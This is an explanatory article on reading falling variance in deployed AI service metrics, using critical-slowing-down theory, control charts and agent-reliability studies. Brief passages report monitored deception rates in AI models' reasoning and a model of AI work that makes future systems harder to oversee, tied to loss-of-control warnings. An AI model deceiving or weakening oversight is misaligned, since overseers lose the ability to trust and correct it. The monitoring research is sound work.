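# Falling variance in AI deployment metrics as a warning of hidden fragility

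## Resilience, variance and the metrics of a deployed AI system

A deployment metric is a number that the operator of an AI system tracks while the system is in use, such as the share of answers with an error, the number of incidents in a month, or the rate of user complaints. Operators mostly watch the metric's level, but they also notice how much it fluctuates. The usual measure of fluctuation is variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean or trend. A fall in variance makes the service look better controlled, and often it is. But a system that is losing its ability to recover can also fluctuate little. Ecologists and climate scientists study fluctuations in lakes, forests and ocean currents for signs of this loss.

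Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant for its customers and divides each week's complaints by the week's conversations. For a year the rate wandered between 0.8% and 1.6%. For the past six months it has stayed within a tenth of a point of 1.2%. The average has not moved; only the swings have gone. Perhaps engineers removed the faults behind the bad weeks, and the service improved. Perhaps the shocks have simply been smaller of late while the service has lost resilience, so that the next bad week will last a month or never end. Or a redesign moved the complaint button two menus down, and annoyed customers now give up before they find it. That would be concealment: a fall in a metric that comes from hiding problems from whoever measures them, whether or not anyone intended it. The operator's chart looks the same in all three cases. (The variance here is variance over time. Variance across users,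 or across repeated runs of one prompt, is a different quantity and may move differently.)

### A ball in a valley

Resilience is the ability to return to the normal state after a disturbance. The standard picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the valley floor is its normal state. Gusts of wind push the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. The basin is the range of positions from which it rolls back; if it passes the ridge, it ends up in the next valley. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the review that brought the idea to a wide scientific audience, point out that a system can lose resilience in two ways at once, as the basin shrinks and recovery from small pushes slows down.

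Both happen because the landscape changes. A slowly changing condition, such as the harvest from a fish stock or the workload of a support team, flattens the valley and lowers the ridge. The tipping point is the value of that condition at which the present normal state stops being stable. The ball may hardly move before then, so the level of a metric is a poor guide to how close the tipping point is.

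A small equation shows how these quantities change together. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, use a system whose state Φ changes at the rate Φ − Φ³/3 − μ, where μ is the slowly changing condition. When μ is zero, the ball rests at Φ = 1.73 and the ridge is at Φ = 0. As μ grows, the valley floor and the ridge move closer, until they meet at μ = 2/3 and the valley vanishes. The recovery rate, the speed at which a small deviation shrinks, is Φ² − 1, where Φ is the resting state.

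| Condition μ | Resting state | Distance to the ridge | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.375 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.624 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.667 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the condition has moved about 94% of the way to the tipping point. The resting state has fallen by less than a third, while the recovery rate and the distance to the ridge have each fallen by more than three quarters.

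### The linear model

Near the valley floor the exact shape of the landscape hardly matters, and one line of mathematics describes the motion. Let x be the deviation of a metric from its normal value. Then

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

In a short time dt, the deviation shrinks by the fraction λ dt, and a random shock σ dW pushes it up or down. The recovery rate λ is positive here, and zero would mean no recovery. (Scheffer and colleagues give it the opposite sign.) The disturbance strength σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is noise with mean zero and variance dt. This model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

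Two results follow. In each short interval the shocks add σ² dt to the variance, and recovery removes 2λ dt times the variance already there; the 2 appears because variance is a squared quantity. When the two flows balance,

variance = σ²/(2λ)

The other result concerns memory. After a gap of length Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any deviation is left, and the shocks that arrived in between have nothing to do with it. So the correlation between each reading and the one before it, the lag-1 autocorrelation or AC1, is

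AC1 = exp(−λΔt)

The bank's readings are weekly, so Δt is one week, and we set σ² = 1. When λ = 1, the variance is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.37. If the recovery rate falls to λ = 0.25 and the shocks stay the same, the variance rises to 2 and AC1 to 0.78. A deviation that used to halve in about five days now takes nearly three weeks. The swings are twice as wide, and a bad week now predicts another bad week fairly well.

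This decline of the recovery rate towards zero as a tipping point nears is called critical slowing down. With constant shocks, it would multiply the variance by 1.6 in the second row of the table above and by 4.5 in the third. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated harvested population. Far from the threshold, the standard deviation was 0.016 and the correlation between successive states was 0.76; close to it, they were 0.091 and 0.90. The standard warning is therefore a *rise* in both variance and autocorrelation, and Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) describe this simultaneous increase as the proposed signal.

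The bank's variance could have fallen because λ rose, which would be an improvement, or because σ shrank, which may reflect nothing more than a quiet half-year. Variance can fall even while λ is falling, provided σ² falls faster, and Scheffer and colleagues allowed in 2009 that a slowing system might track outside fluctuations less closely and so vary less. AC1 is more informative about λ because it does not depend on σ. An analyst who trusts the model can calculate λ as −ln(AC1)/Δt, and then σ² as 2λ times the variance. Under the model, a complaint rate that has become steadier while its AC1 climbed from 0.37 to 0.78 is recovering more slowly from disturbances, whereas a drop in AC1 would mean faster recovery.

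### What the formulas take for granted

All of this assumes that the system has one main variable, shocks are small, conditions change slowly, and the type of noise stays the same. A deployed AI system can violate each of these assumptions.

The single variable x is a simplification, since real systems have many parts and only some combination of them loses stability. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, a 2026 review, states that a metric can serve as a warning only if it moves strongly with the pattern of deviation that is becoming unstable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) examines three simple multidimensional systems and finds that the classical indicators may appear only very close to the threshold, even though the tipping mechanism is unchanged.

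A robotics simulation shows how a badly chosen metric can delay the warning of a failure. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart that keeps a pole upright by moving back and forth, and increased the force that topples the pole in steps. They ran 100 noisy simulations at each setting. At half the normal force, the median lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) of the cart's motor response was 0.73 and the pole's average angular error was 0.0029 radians. At twice the normal force, AC1 rose to 0.79 but the error was 0.0028, no worse than before. At two and a half times, AC1 reached 0.83 and the error jumped to about 0.010. At three times, the pole fell in 98% of runs. Someone who watched only the error, which is what most dashboards for AI services show, would have learned of the problem one step before the fall.

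It matters that the shocks are small because the linear model does not include the ridge. A single large push can carry the ball over the ridge even from a healthy valley, without any slowing down beforehand. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by slow drift in a condition, by noise, and by a condition changing too fast; the slowing-down indicators suit slow drift. Van Beers and colleagues likewise expect no warning before an immediate, catastrophic fault. In an AI service, such faults would include a botched model update or a newly published attack that works on the first day.

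To find how slowly conditions must change for the indicators to work, Clarke and colleagues simulated thousands of series that approached a tipping point and thousands that did not, and scored how well the indicators told them apart. Indicators computed over time worked only when the system responded roughly ten times faster than its conditions changed. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2026 model of AI development, puts major model releases at about one every six months. A complaint rate with λ = 0.25 per week has a recovery time of four weeks, so major releases are only six to seven recovery times apart, and smaller updates to prompts, filters and tools come much more often. This rough inference from two separate sources suggests that many services change too quickly for the method. Six months of weekly data is also only 26 readings, and Scheffer and colleagues warn that detecting a rise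 in autocorrelation may require long series.

If shocks to the system start to arrive in runs, or change in strength, a metric's variance and autocorrelation also change. According to the 2026 ecological review, both can rise in a purely linear system with no tipping point, because correlated noise has changed over time. A marketing campaign that brings in a month of inexperienced users could raise the variance and autocorrelation of a complaint rate, and the end of the campaign could lower them.

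### Outputs, incidents and complaints

The metrics that operators track fall into three families, and they sit at different distances from the AI system.

Output metrics, such as error rates, refusal rates and the share of responses that a filter flags, describe what the system produces. EleutherAI quotes OpenAI as finding deception in about 4.8% of cases for the model o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2 thinking, based on monitoring of the models' written reasoning in production. Dashboards often show output metrics beside availability, but the two measure different things. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on AI in financial firms, points out that monitoring built for outages will show a service as healthy while its decisions get worse. It recommends tracking the distribution of inputs and the calibration of outputs (whether cases the system gives a 90% probability turn out as expected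 90% of the time), and setting in advance the level of miscalibration that counts as failure.

Incident metrics count events such as a leak of personal data or an agent wrongly deleting files. The count depends on what the operator calls an incident. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally before or without releasing it, recommends a wide definition that includes any case that invalidates or weakens a claim in the system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. A company that counted only events with a financial loss would record fewer incidents over the same period.

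Complaints stand furthest away. A complaint requires a user who noticed a problem, thought it worth the trouble and found the form.

An incident enters the count only if a person or program detects it, someone reports it, and a reviewer classifies it. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the count. Automated output metrics skip the human report but still depend on detection. In EleutherAI's model, the observed rate of misbehaviour is the true rate times the fraction that monitoring covers. The linear model omits these steps and treats x as the state of the system, but an operator sees that state only through detection, reporting and classification, any of which can change by itself.

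### What could recover, and from what

To apply the theory to a complaint rate or an error rate, we need to specify what the ball represents, what pushes it and what brings it back. No source settles this for AI services, so what follows is an inference from the definitions.

For an output metric, the state could be the current share of wrong answers, given the model, its instructions, the documents it consults and the traffic it receives. A shock might be a corrupted data feed or an influx of unusual requests. A model with fixed weights does not recover on its own, so if its error rate returns to normal after a bad day, either the bad input stopped or something outside the model corrected the problem, such as a retry, a refreshed database or an employee who rewrote an instruction. λ therefore describes the model, software and staff together. If the errors on successive days are unrelated,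 the fluctuations are sampling noise, so there is no slow return to measure and AC1 will be near zero however fragile the service is.

The picture fits better inside a single long task, where an AI agent builds on its own earlier steps and can get stuck in a mistaken belief. *World Model Science* (2026) tested for that in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. The agents left incorrect belief states quickly, but they often left successful ones too. In the terms used here, the valleys were shallow. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) found something closer to a tipping point. Agents on long tasks worked reliably until the amount they had to keep track of passed a critical value, which differed between models, and then performance dropped sharply. This is evidence of a threshold, but it does not yet show that recovery slows before the threshold,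 as the two formulas require.

Incident counts fit the model less well. The natural choice of state is the stock of hazards in the system, such as unpatched weaknesses, and recovery is the pace at which engineers clear them. Nobody observes that stock, only the number of incidents, which depends partly on the stock and partly on luck. That number is a small whole number that cannot go below zero, whereas the model applies to a continuous quantity that fluctuates evenly in both directions.

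If the metric is complaints, the state would be user dissatisfaction, a shock might be a bad release or an unflattering news story, and recovery would come through repairs, refunds and forgetting. But the complaint rate can also return to normal because the angriest customers close their accounts, and the λ estimated from the linear model would still look healthy.

The analogy is weakest in assuming a second valley. A tipping point of the kind in the table requires a feedback that, once strong enough, drives the system away from its old state. For example, errors might create work for human reviewers, who catch fewer errors when overloaded, and the uncaught errors would create more work. A service with that loop could have a good state and a bad state with a ridge between them. Without any such loop, a service may recover slowly for years and never tip. Scheffer and colleagues add that the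 same signals can appear, in weaker form, near thresholds that involve no catastrophic jump. An operator who wants to read slow recovery as a warning of collapse should be able to name the feedback that would cause it.

### From ecology to AI

The 2009 review was appealing because its argument was general. It argued that systems near a critical point behave alike whatever they are made of, so one set of indicators might work for lakes, epileptic seizures and financial markets. Writers on AI risk have also hoped to use such indicators, mostly for whole societies. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe through many smaller disruptions that wear down economic and political resilience until some trigger causes collapse. The paper cites Scheffer and colleagues on critical thresholds and calls for monitoring that would "identify early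 warning signals of system destabilization", but it does not specify the signals.

EleutherAI's model is more quantitative. It tracks the share of AI development work that goes into making future systems harder to oversee, and the group offers it as one component of a future warning system for loss of control. In the group's simulations, 35% of sampled futures end well. The figure is 60% if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, and 29% if it is above that level. These figures depend on the level of observed misbehaviour, not its variance, and the group concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels, starting from normal operation with no observed indicators.

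The closest engineering evidence comes from physical machines. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates indicators based on critical slowing down in drone experiments, and suggests that the method could extend to reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars. A customer assistant doesn't have a controller, a fast physical response or plenty of data per second in the same sense that a drone does.

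No published study appears to have taken the error rate, incident count or complaint rate of a deployed AI service, estimated its recovery over time and checked whether trouble followed. The closest attempt used a simulation. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents running on GPT-4o in a small community where they had to work, share and consume resources to survive. The researchers then strengthened or removed particular values in the agents' instructions. Removing benevolence or security quickly collapsed the population. The average population over a run changed abruptly when they removed benevolence from about a quarter of the agents, or emphasised power in about three quarters. Zhang and colleagues call these points "phase-transition-like". However, they come from separate runs at five fixed shares, so they suggest a threshold but don't show whether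 recovery slows as a community drifts towards it.

Other work on language models trains a detector on the model's internal activity instead of using the statistics of fluctuations. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) did this for responses that degenerate into repetitive loops. On Apertus and Llama, the detectors raised an alarm before the loop began in more than half of cases. On Mistral, they detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started.

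## When falling variance is a real improvement, and when it is arithmetic

Factory engineers have treated steadier measurements as good news for about a century, and they are usually right. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming helped spread the method. It grew into statistical process control, which sorts variation by cause. Common causes are the many small influences that always act on a process, such as the mix of easy and hard questions that the bank's assistant receives. Special causes are what the SAS software manual *Uses of Shewhart Charts* calls "local, sporadic problems", such as the failure of one machine. For the bank, the equivalent might be a day when the assistant quoted last year's fees.

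A control chart shows the metric over time, with a centre line at its mean and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) If only common causes act and the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, so a reading outside them is worth investigating. A process can also have a problem when every reading is inside the limits. Open Oregon's *12.1 Introduction to Control Charts* gives the example of 30 readings of which the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last 5 below it. One common rule flags fifteen readings in a row within one standard deviation of the centre, because any given fifteen would all fall that close by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Often the reason is that the process has improved and the old limits are now too wide.

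Lower variance can make a metric exceed its limit far less often. Suppose the bank can tolerate a weekly complaint rate of up to 1.6%, and the rate has a mean of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The rate then exceeds the limit about once a year. If the standard deviation halves, it does so about once in 600 years, provided the same causes keep acting with the same strength. A service approaching a tipping point does not meet that condition.

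Deming taught that staff can remove special causes one by one, but only a change to the process itself reduces common-cause variation. He also warned against tampering, which means adjusting a process in response to ordinary noise. Suppose an assistant's weekly complaint rates vary independently, and after each reading a team changes the assistant's instructions by just enough to cancel the latest deviation. Each new reading then contains its own noise minus the previous week's, so the variance doubles. If the team stops making these adjustments, the variance halves and customers actually get a steadier service.

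### Weaker shocks or faster recovery

In the linear model, variance equals σ²/(2λ), so engineers have two good ways to reduce it. They can weaken the shocks (lower σ²) by cleaning the documents the assistant consults, fixing bugs, or testing updates on a few users first. They can also speed up recovery (raise λ) by rolling back bad releases faster, improving automatic error correction, or adding staff to repair what went wrong. Halving σ² and doubling λ each halve the variance, as the second and third rows of this table show.

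| Case | σ² | λ per week | Variance | AC1 | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 5 days |
| Weaker shocks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 5 days |
| Faster recovery | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.5 days |
| Much weaker shocks, slower recovery | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 19 days |

Only faster recovery adds resilience. If a shock raises the complaint rate by one unit, the excess over all the following weeks adds up to 1/λ, where λ is the recovery rate. Doubling λ therefore halves the damage from every shock, including kinds that nobody foresaw. Making shocks smaller is also useful, because most of a customer's bad experiences come from ordinary problems, but it doesn't help the service recover faster from a large shock that still occurs.

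### One number, two unknowns

In the last row of the table, recovery has become four times slower, yet the variance has fallen by a fifth because the shocks have weakened even more. An operator who knows only that the variance went from 0.5 to 0.4 can't tell this case from a modest improvement, since infinitely many pairs of σ² and λ give 0.4. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, make the same point about climate data, where a rise in variance can come from either lost resilience or stronger noise.

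The loss becomes visible when the shocks return to their old strength. The variance then jumps to four times its starting value, and a single one-unit shock causes four units of excess complaints instead of one.

A control chart can make matters worse here. Many charts set their limits from the differences between neighbouring readings. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* contrasts this short-term estimate of spread with the ordinary standard deviation over a long period. If the operator keeps the original limits, the share of readings outside them falls from about 1.7% to 0.8%, and the chart looks better. If the operator recalculates the limits, they narrow considerably, because neighbouring readings resemble each other when recovery is slow. About 16% of readings then fall outside the limits, and someone is likely to dismiss them as false alarms.

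Autocorrelation provides a second equation for the two unknowns. An analyst can fit a line that predicts each week's reading from the one before. Its slope estimates AC1, and the variance left over is what new shocks added during the week. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) gives this leftover variance as the total variance times (1 − AC1²). Between the first and last rows of the table, it falls from 0.43 to 0.16 while AC1 rises from 0.37 to 0.78, so the analyst can see both that the shocks shrank and that each reading came to depend more on the previous week's.

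They differ in theory but are hard to tell apart in practice. With 26 weekly readings before the change and 26 after, the standard errors of the two AC1 estimates are about 0.18 and 0.12, so even a fourfold slowdown produces a difference of less than two standard errors. Better estimators only partly solve this. *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* (2023) compared a direct estimate of λ with variance and AC1 on 1,000 simulated series. The direct estimate was more reliable when the noise itself changed, but variance and AC1 detected a slowdown more often on short records. Smith and colleagues' method handles missing data and seasonal cycles within one regression, which would suit complaint data with a holiday peak, though they applied it to vegetation, ice cores and glaciers.

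### Have AI agents become more consistent?

Shocks to an AI service come partly from the model itself, which may handle the same request well one day and badly the next. If newer models vary less from run to run, that would be a real reason for output metrics to become steadier. This variance is measured across repeated runs of one task, so there is no time series from which to estimate λ.

The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks, GAIA (165 research and reasoning questions) and τ-bench (26 simulated airline customer-service cases). To score consistency separately from accuracy, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaged the results over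 tasks. Each task's score equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome and 0.25 is its maximum, reached when p is one half. An agent therefore scores 1 on a task if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability, which includes consistency, on τ-bench over 24 months of releases, but barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, reports outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87 for the two benchmarks combined. The least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.80 for consistency, while an agent that gets 50.3% right scores 0.55. The result pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show accuracy rising from 60.3% to 79.5% between the two OpenAI models,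 but consistency rising only from 0.795 to 0.829. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Other tests from the first half of 2026 also found that agents solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 attempt desktop tasks ten times each. It solved about 78% of them at least once and about 36% all ten times. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs but only one in all three.

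The best evidence of progress is *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), in which agents had to identify the component at fault in 90 real or staged failures of cloud software. The share of cases that an agent solved in some but not all of three passes fell from 32–36% with GPT-6 Luna to 7–8% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The share solved at least once rose by only 2–7 points, so most of the improvement was in consistency.

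Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain so large a drop. Sol, working through the coding agent Codex, was right 87% of the time. If it had an 87% chance of being right on every case, independently in each pass, about a third of the cases would have had mixed results. Instead, Sol's failures are concentrated in a few cases that it gets wrong every time, and an operator can learn to route those to a person. However, this compares a mid-tier model with a stronger one, rather than one product over time. Diagnosis also has a definite answer in the data, which may make consistency easier than in GAIA's open-ended research. So the newest models can be much steadier on some tasks, but the longer record doesn't justify assuming that a given service will be.

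Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested ways to make an agent steadier, and these roughly match the two routes in the formula. Clearer instructions, which remove a source of disturbance, raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs from 45% to 58%. Retries with feedback from a simulated user act more like recovery, and with up to five of them GPT-5's share reached 63%. Retries with feedback also raised Kimi 2.5's share from 36% to 63%. Real customers would give poorer feedback than the simulated user, which knew how the benchmark would judge the task. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words was less dependable, because it made two smaller models steadier but a third worse.

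A consistent agent may be consistently wrong, and it may recover badly when something unusual happens. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes that test reports list recovery success and time to safety separately from consistency. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to recovery by making tool calls fail on purpose and dividing each agent's accuracy under these faults by its normal accuracy. Most models scored near the maximum, but the test was gentle. According to the published pseudocode, the testing program injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times before the agent saw an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls.

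### Steadier by arithmetic

Variance can fall without any change in the service, most commonly because usage has grown. If each of n conversations leads to a complaint with probability p, independently of the others, the weekly complaint rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 1% complaint rate, this is 0.10 percentage points at 10,000 conversations a week and 0.01 points at a million. The same growth raises the standard deviation of the *number* of complaints from about 10 to about 100.

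Growth in the number of conversations could account for the bank's whole chart, without better engineering, lost resilience or a hidden complaint button. If the assistant handled about 4,000 conversations a week, sampling noise around a constant rate of 1.2% would typically produce a year of readings between 0.8% and 1.6%. At a little under 50,000 a week, six months of readings would typically stay within a tenth of a percentage point of 1.2%. The bank could have seen that growth if it rolled out the assistant to all its branches between the two periods.

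Shared causes limit this effect. A bad release annoys thousands of customers at once, so adding more conversations does not average it out. The variance of the observed rate is therefore the variance of the underlying rate plus p(1 − p)/n, and only the second part shrinks with volume. A control chart for proportions accounts for the second part with limits that narrow as n grows. For a 1% rate, the limits are 0.70% and 1.30% with 10,000 conversations, and 0.97% and 1.03% with a million.

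Growth in traffic can also change the observed autocorrelation. Suppose the underlying rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and an AC1 of 0.37. At 10,000 conversations a week, most of the observed variance is sampling noise, and the observed AC1 is only 0.07. At a million, the noise is almost gone, and the observed AC1 is 0.35. Variance has fallen by nearly four fifths and AC1 has risen fivefold, as could happen if shocks had weakened and recovery had slowed, but only the number of conversations has changed. An analyst should subtract the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, from the observed variance before estimating λ from either the variance or the AC1.

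A longer averaging window has similar effects. If weekly readings are independent, a four-week average has a quarter of their variance. If AC1 is 0.37, as at the starting point in the table, the variance still falls by 57%. Successive values of a four-week rolling average, updated weekly, share three of their four weeks, so the averages have an AC1 of 0.75 even when the weekly readings are independent. Averaging also reduces fast fluctuations more than slow ones, which do not cancel within a month. From the first row of the table to the last, the variance of weekly readings fell from 0.50 to 0.40, but the variance of four-week averages rose from 0.21 to 0.30. A manager who sees weekly readings and one who sees four-week averages could therefore disagree about whether the service had become steadier.

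Averaging over tasks can also hide inconsistency. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points over three complete runs. Many individual tasks could still have flipped between success and failure from run to run, because the flips mostly cancel in the total. Some of the variation may also come from the scoring, since an AI judge's totals had a standard deviation of about one point when it scored the same GPT-5.4 attempts three times.

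A metric with a floor or a ceiling varies less as it approaches that limit. When an error rate p falls from 5% to 0.5%, the variance of each outcome, p(1 − p), falls almost tenfold. That drop follows from the lower error rate and is no extra evidence of control. A cap can remove variation altogether, so a capped score can stay flat while the agent's behaviour changes a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues limit their fault score to 1, and on the Princeton tracker eight of the 15 agents have a combined score of 1.00, including the one that gets 16.7% of tasks right.

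A new definition can also reduce measured variance. The first version of the Princeton consistency formula overestimated the variance of the five runs, so every task with mixed outcomes scored 0. Under the corrected formula, a task that an agent passes four times in five scores 0.36. The correction raised the consistency scores of agents in the earlier results, although they had run no new tasks.

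A subtler version of this can affect complaint metrics, because companies now use language models to sort complaints into themes. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about the same 1,000 customer comments, ten times each. They measured theme churn, which is 0 when two runs return the same themes and 1 when they have none in common. Churn averaged 0.77 when the model grouped the comments afresh each time. It fell to 0.10 when the model looked up categories that an earlier process had assigned to each comment, and the counts for matching themes were identical in every pair of runs. If a bank switched to the second method, its chart of complaints by theme would become steadier at once, even if its customers' complaints had not changed. The categories may still be wrong, and Bagal and colleagues warn that rebuilding them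 could bring the instability back.

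## How variance can fall before, and after, an abrupt change

A larger user base or a new way of sorting complaints can make a metric steadier while the service stays the same. A metric can also become steadier because the service is close to an abrupt change. In the linear model, variance is σ²/(2λ), so it should rise as the recovery rate λ falls, unless the shocks also weaken. But the approach to a tipping point can itself reduce the effect of the shocks, and some abrupt changes happen without λ falling first.

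### Shocks that matter less near the threshold

The linear model adds each shock directly to the metric, just as taking fish out of a lake directly changes the number of fish. Many shocks work indirectly. A dry summer, for example, reduces the food supply, and the number of fish then adjusts. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on early-warning signals, Dakos (2011) worked out how such shocks affect variance over time.

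Suppose that the state x changes at the rate f(x, p), where the condition p fluctuates around its mean. Near the resting state, a small change in p alters the speed of x by f_p times as much. This f_p, the partial derivative of f with respect to p, is the system's sensitivity to the condition. If x now stands for the deviation from the resting state, the linear model becomes

dx = −λx dt + f_p σ dW

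so f_p σ takes the place of σ, and

variance = f_p²σ²/(2λ)

(Dakos writes λ as a negative number, so the formula in the thesis has a minus sign.) The lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) is still exp(−λΔt). Variance falls if the sensitivity f_p shrinks faster than √λ. For instance, if λ drops to a quarter, f_p has to drop by more than half for variance to fall.

Dakos tested this on a standard model of overgrazing. Plant biomass x grows towards the maximum K that the land can carry, and animals eat it at a rate that depends on the grazing pressure c:

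f = x(1 − x/K) − cx²/(x² + 1)

With K = 10, the vegetated state disappears at c ≈ 2.604 and the biomass collapses. Dakos raised c in steps, ran the model for 500 time steps at each value, and averaged the results of 200 simulations. When the growth rate or the grazing pressure fluctuated, variance rose as c approached the collapse point, much as it did with direct shocks to the biomass. When K fluctuated, variance fell over most of the approach and rose only very near the end, although AC1 rose in every case.

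The difference follows from the formulas. The sensitivity to K is x²/K², which shrinks because the biomass x shrinks. The table shows both variances calculated from the formulas for Dakos's model, with each set to 1 at c = 1.

| Grazing c | Biomass | λ | AC1 | Variance, shocks to biomass | Variance, shocks to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.76 |
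| 2.3 | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 2.3 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 0.76 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 20 | 2.0 |

At c = 2.5, grazing has risen about 94% of the way from its starting value to the level that causes the collapse. Recovery is four times slower than at the start, but the variance under shocks to K is still a quarter lower. This variance is clearly above its starting value only in the last row, where a further 0.2% increase in grazing would cause the collapse.

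The direction of the signal depends on which condition fluctuates, which an operator may not know. Dakos thinks variance will probably rise in most real systems, because they receive several kinds of shock at once. Simulations of a lake with several sources of noise suggested the same. Shrinking sensitivity is possible, but probably not the usual case.

In an AI service, customers who ask hard questions could cause both the shocks to the error rate and the recovery from them. The error rate moves as their number varies from week to week, and engineers use their corrections to decide what to fix. If these customers gradually give up on the assistant, the error rate responds less to changes in their number, and faults last longer. If f_p and λ both fall in proportion to the number of these customers, the variance would too, while AC1 should still rise. This is an inference from the formula,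 and nobody appears to have measured it in a deployed service.

### Too slow to follow

Fluctuations in K also move the resting state itself, and a slow system covers only part of the distance to the new resting state before it moves again. Dakos simulated a fast and a slow version of the model. In the slow version, variance did not rise even just before the collapse, because slowing down had left the biomass almost unable to respond to the fluctuations. AC1 rose in both versions, although it started out very high in the slow one.

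The online research notes *Warning signals* object that Dakos's derivation leaves out the timescale of the noise. Let σ_p² be the variance of the fluctuating condition and τ the time over which its fluctuations persist. Balancing the variance that the noise adds against the variance that recovery removes gives

variance = f_p²σ_p²/(λ(λ + 1/τ))

A system can follow its surroundings only if λ is at least about as large as 1/τ, and λ approaches zero as the system nears a tipping point. If a given change in the condition always moves the resting state by the same amount, then f_p is proportional to λ, and the system's variance is λτ/(1 + λτ) times the variance of its target. When λτ falls from 3 to ⅓, the system's variance falls from 75% to 25% of the target's.

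The variance cannot keep falling all the way to the tipping point. Dakos shows that it must eventually grow without limit there, as long as f_p has not reached zero. But the rise may come too late to be useful, as it did in the slow simulation.

The bank's assistant may be a parallel case. It should hand more conversations to staff in weeks when customers ask harder questions. If engineers update the hand-over rule less and less often, the weekly hand-over rate may become very steady because it no longer reflects how hard the questions are. This too is an inference, and it applies to metrics that should vary, where a flat line is a reason to investigate.

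### Slow swings and short records

Sometimes the estimated variance falls even though the true variance is rising. When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, slow swings make up more of its fluctuation, and a short record contains only part of each swing.

If λ for the bank's weekly complaint rate falls from 1 to 0.25 per week and the shocks stay the same, the variance quadruples. But an analyst who measures the variance within eight-week windows, each around its own mean, should expect an estimate only 2.2 times as large as before. If σ² also falls by 60%, the true variance still rises by 60%, but the eight-week estimate falls by about 10%.

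Removing a trend can do the same. Analysts remove trends because an ordinary upward drift in complaints would inflate both variance and AC1. Dakos generated a series in which the dependence of each value on the previous one increased from 0.5 to 0.99, so the true variance rose from 0.33 to 12.6. The estimated variance still rose after Dakos subtracted a very smooth trend line, but it fell with a more flexible line, which also removed the larger swings. AC1 rose in both cases. A dashboard that plots complaints as deviations from a rolling monthly average applies a similar filter.

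In another of Dakos's simulations, the analysis used windows of 100 readings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises and 0 for one without a trend, was 0.55 for AC1 but 0.16 for variance. A team with two years of weekly data has about 100 readings, enough to fill only one such window.

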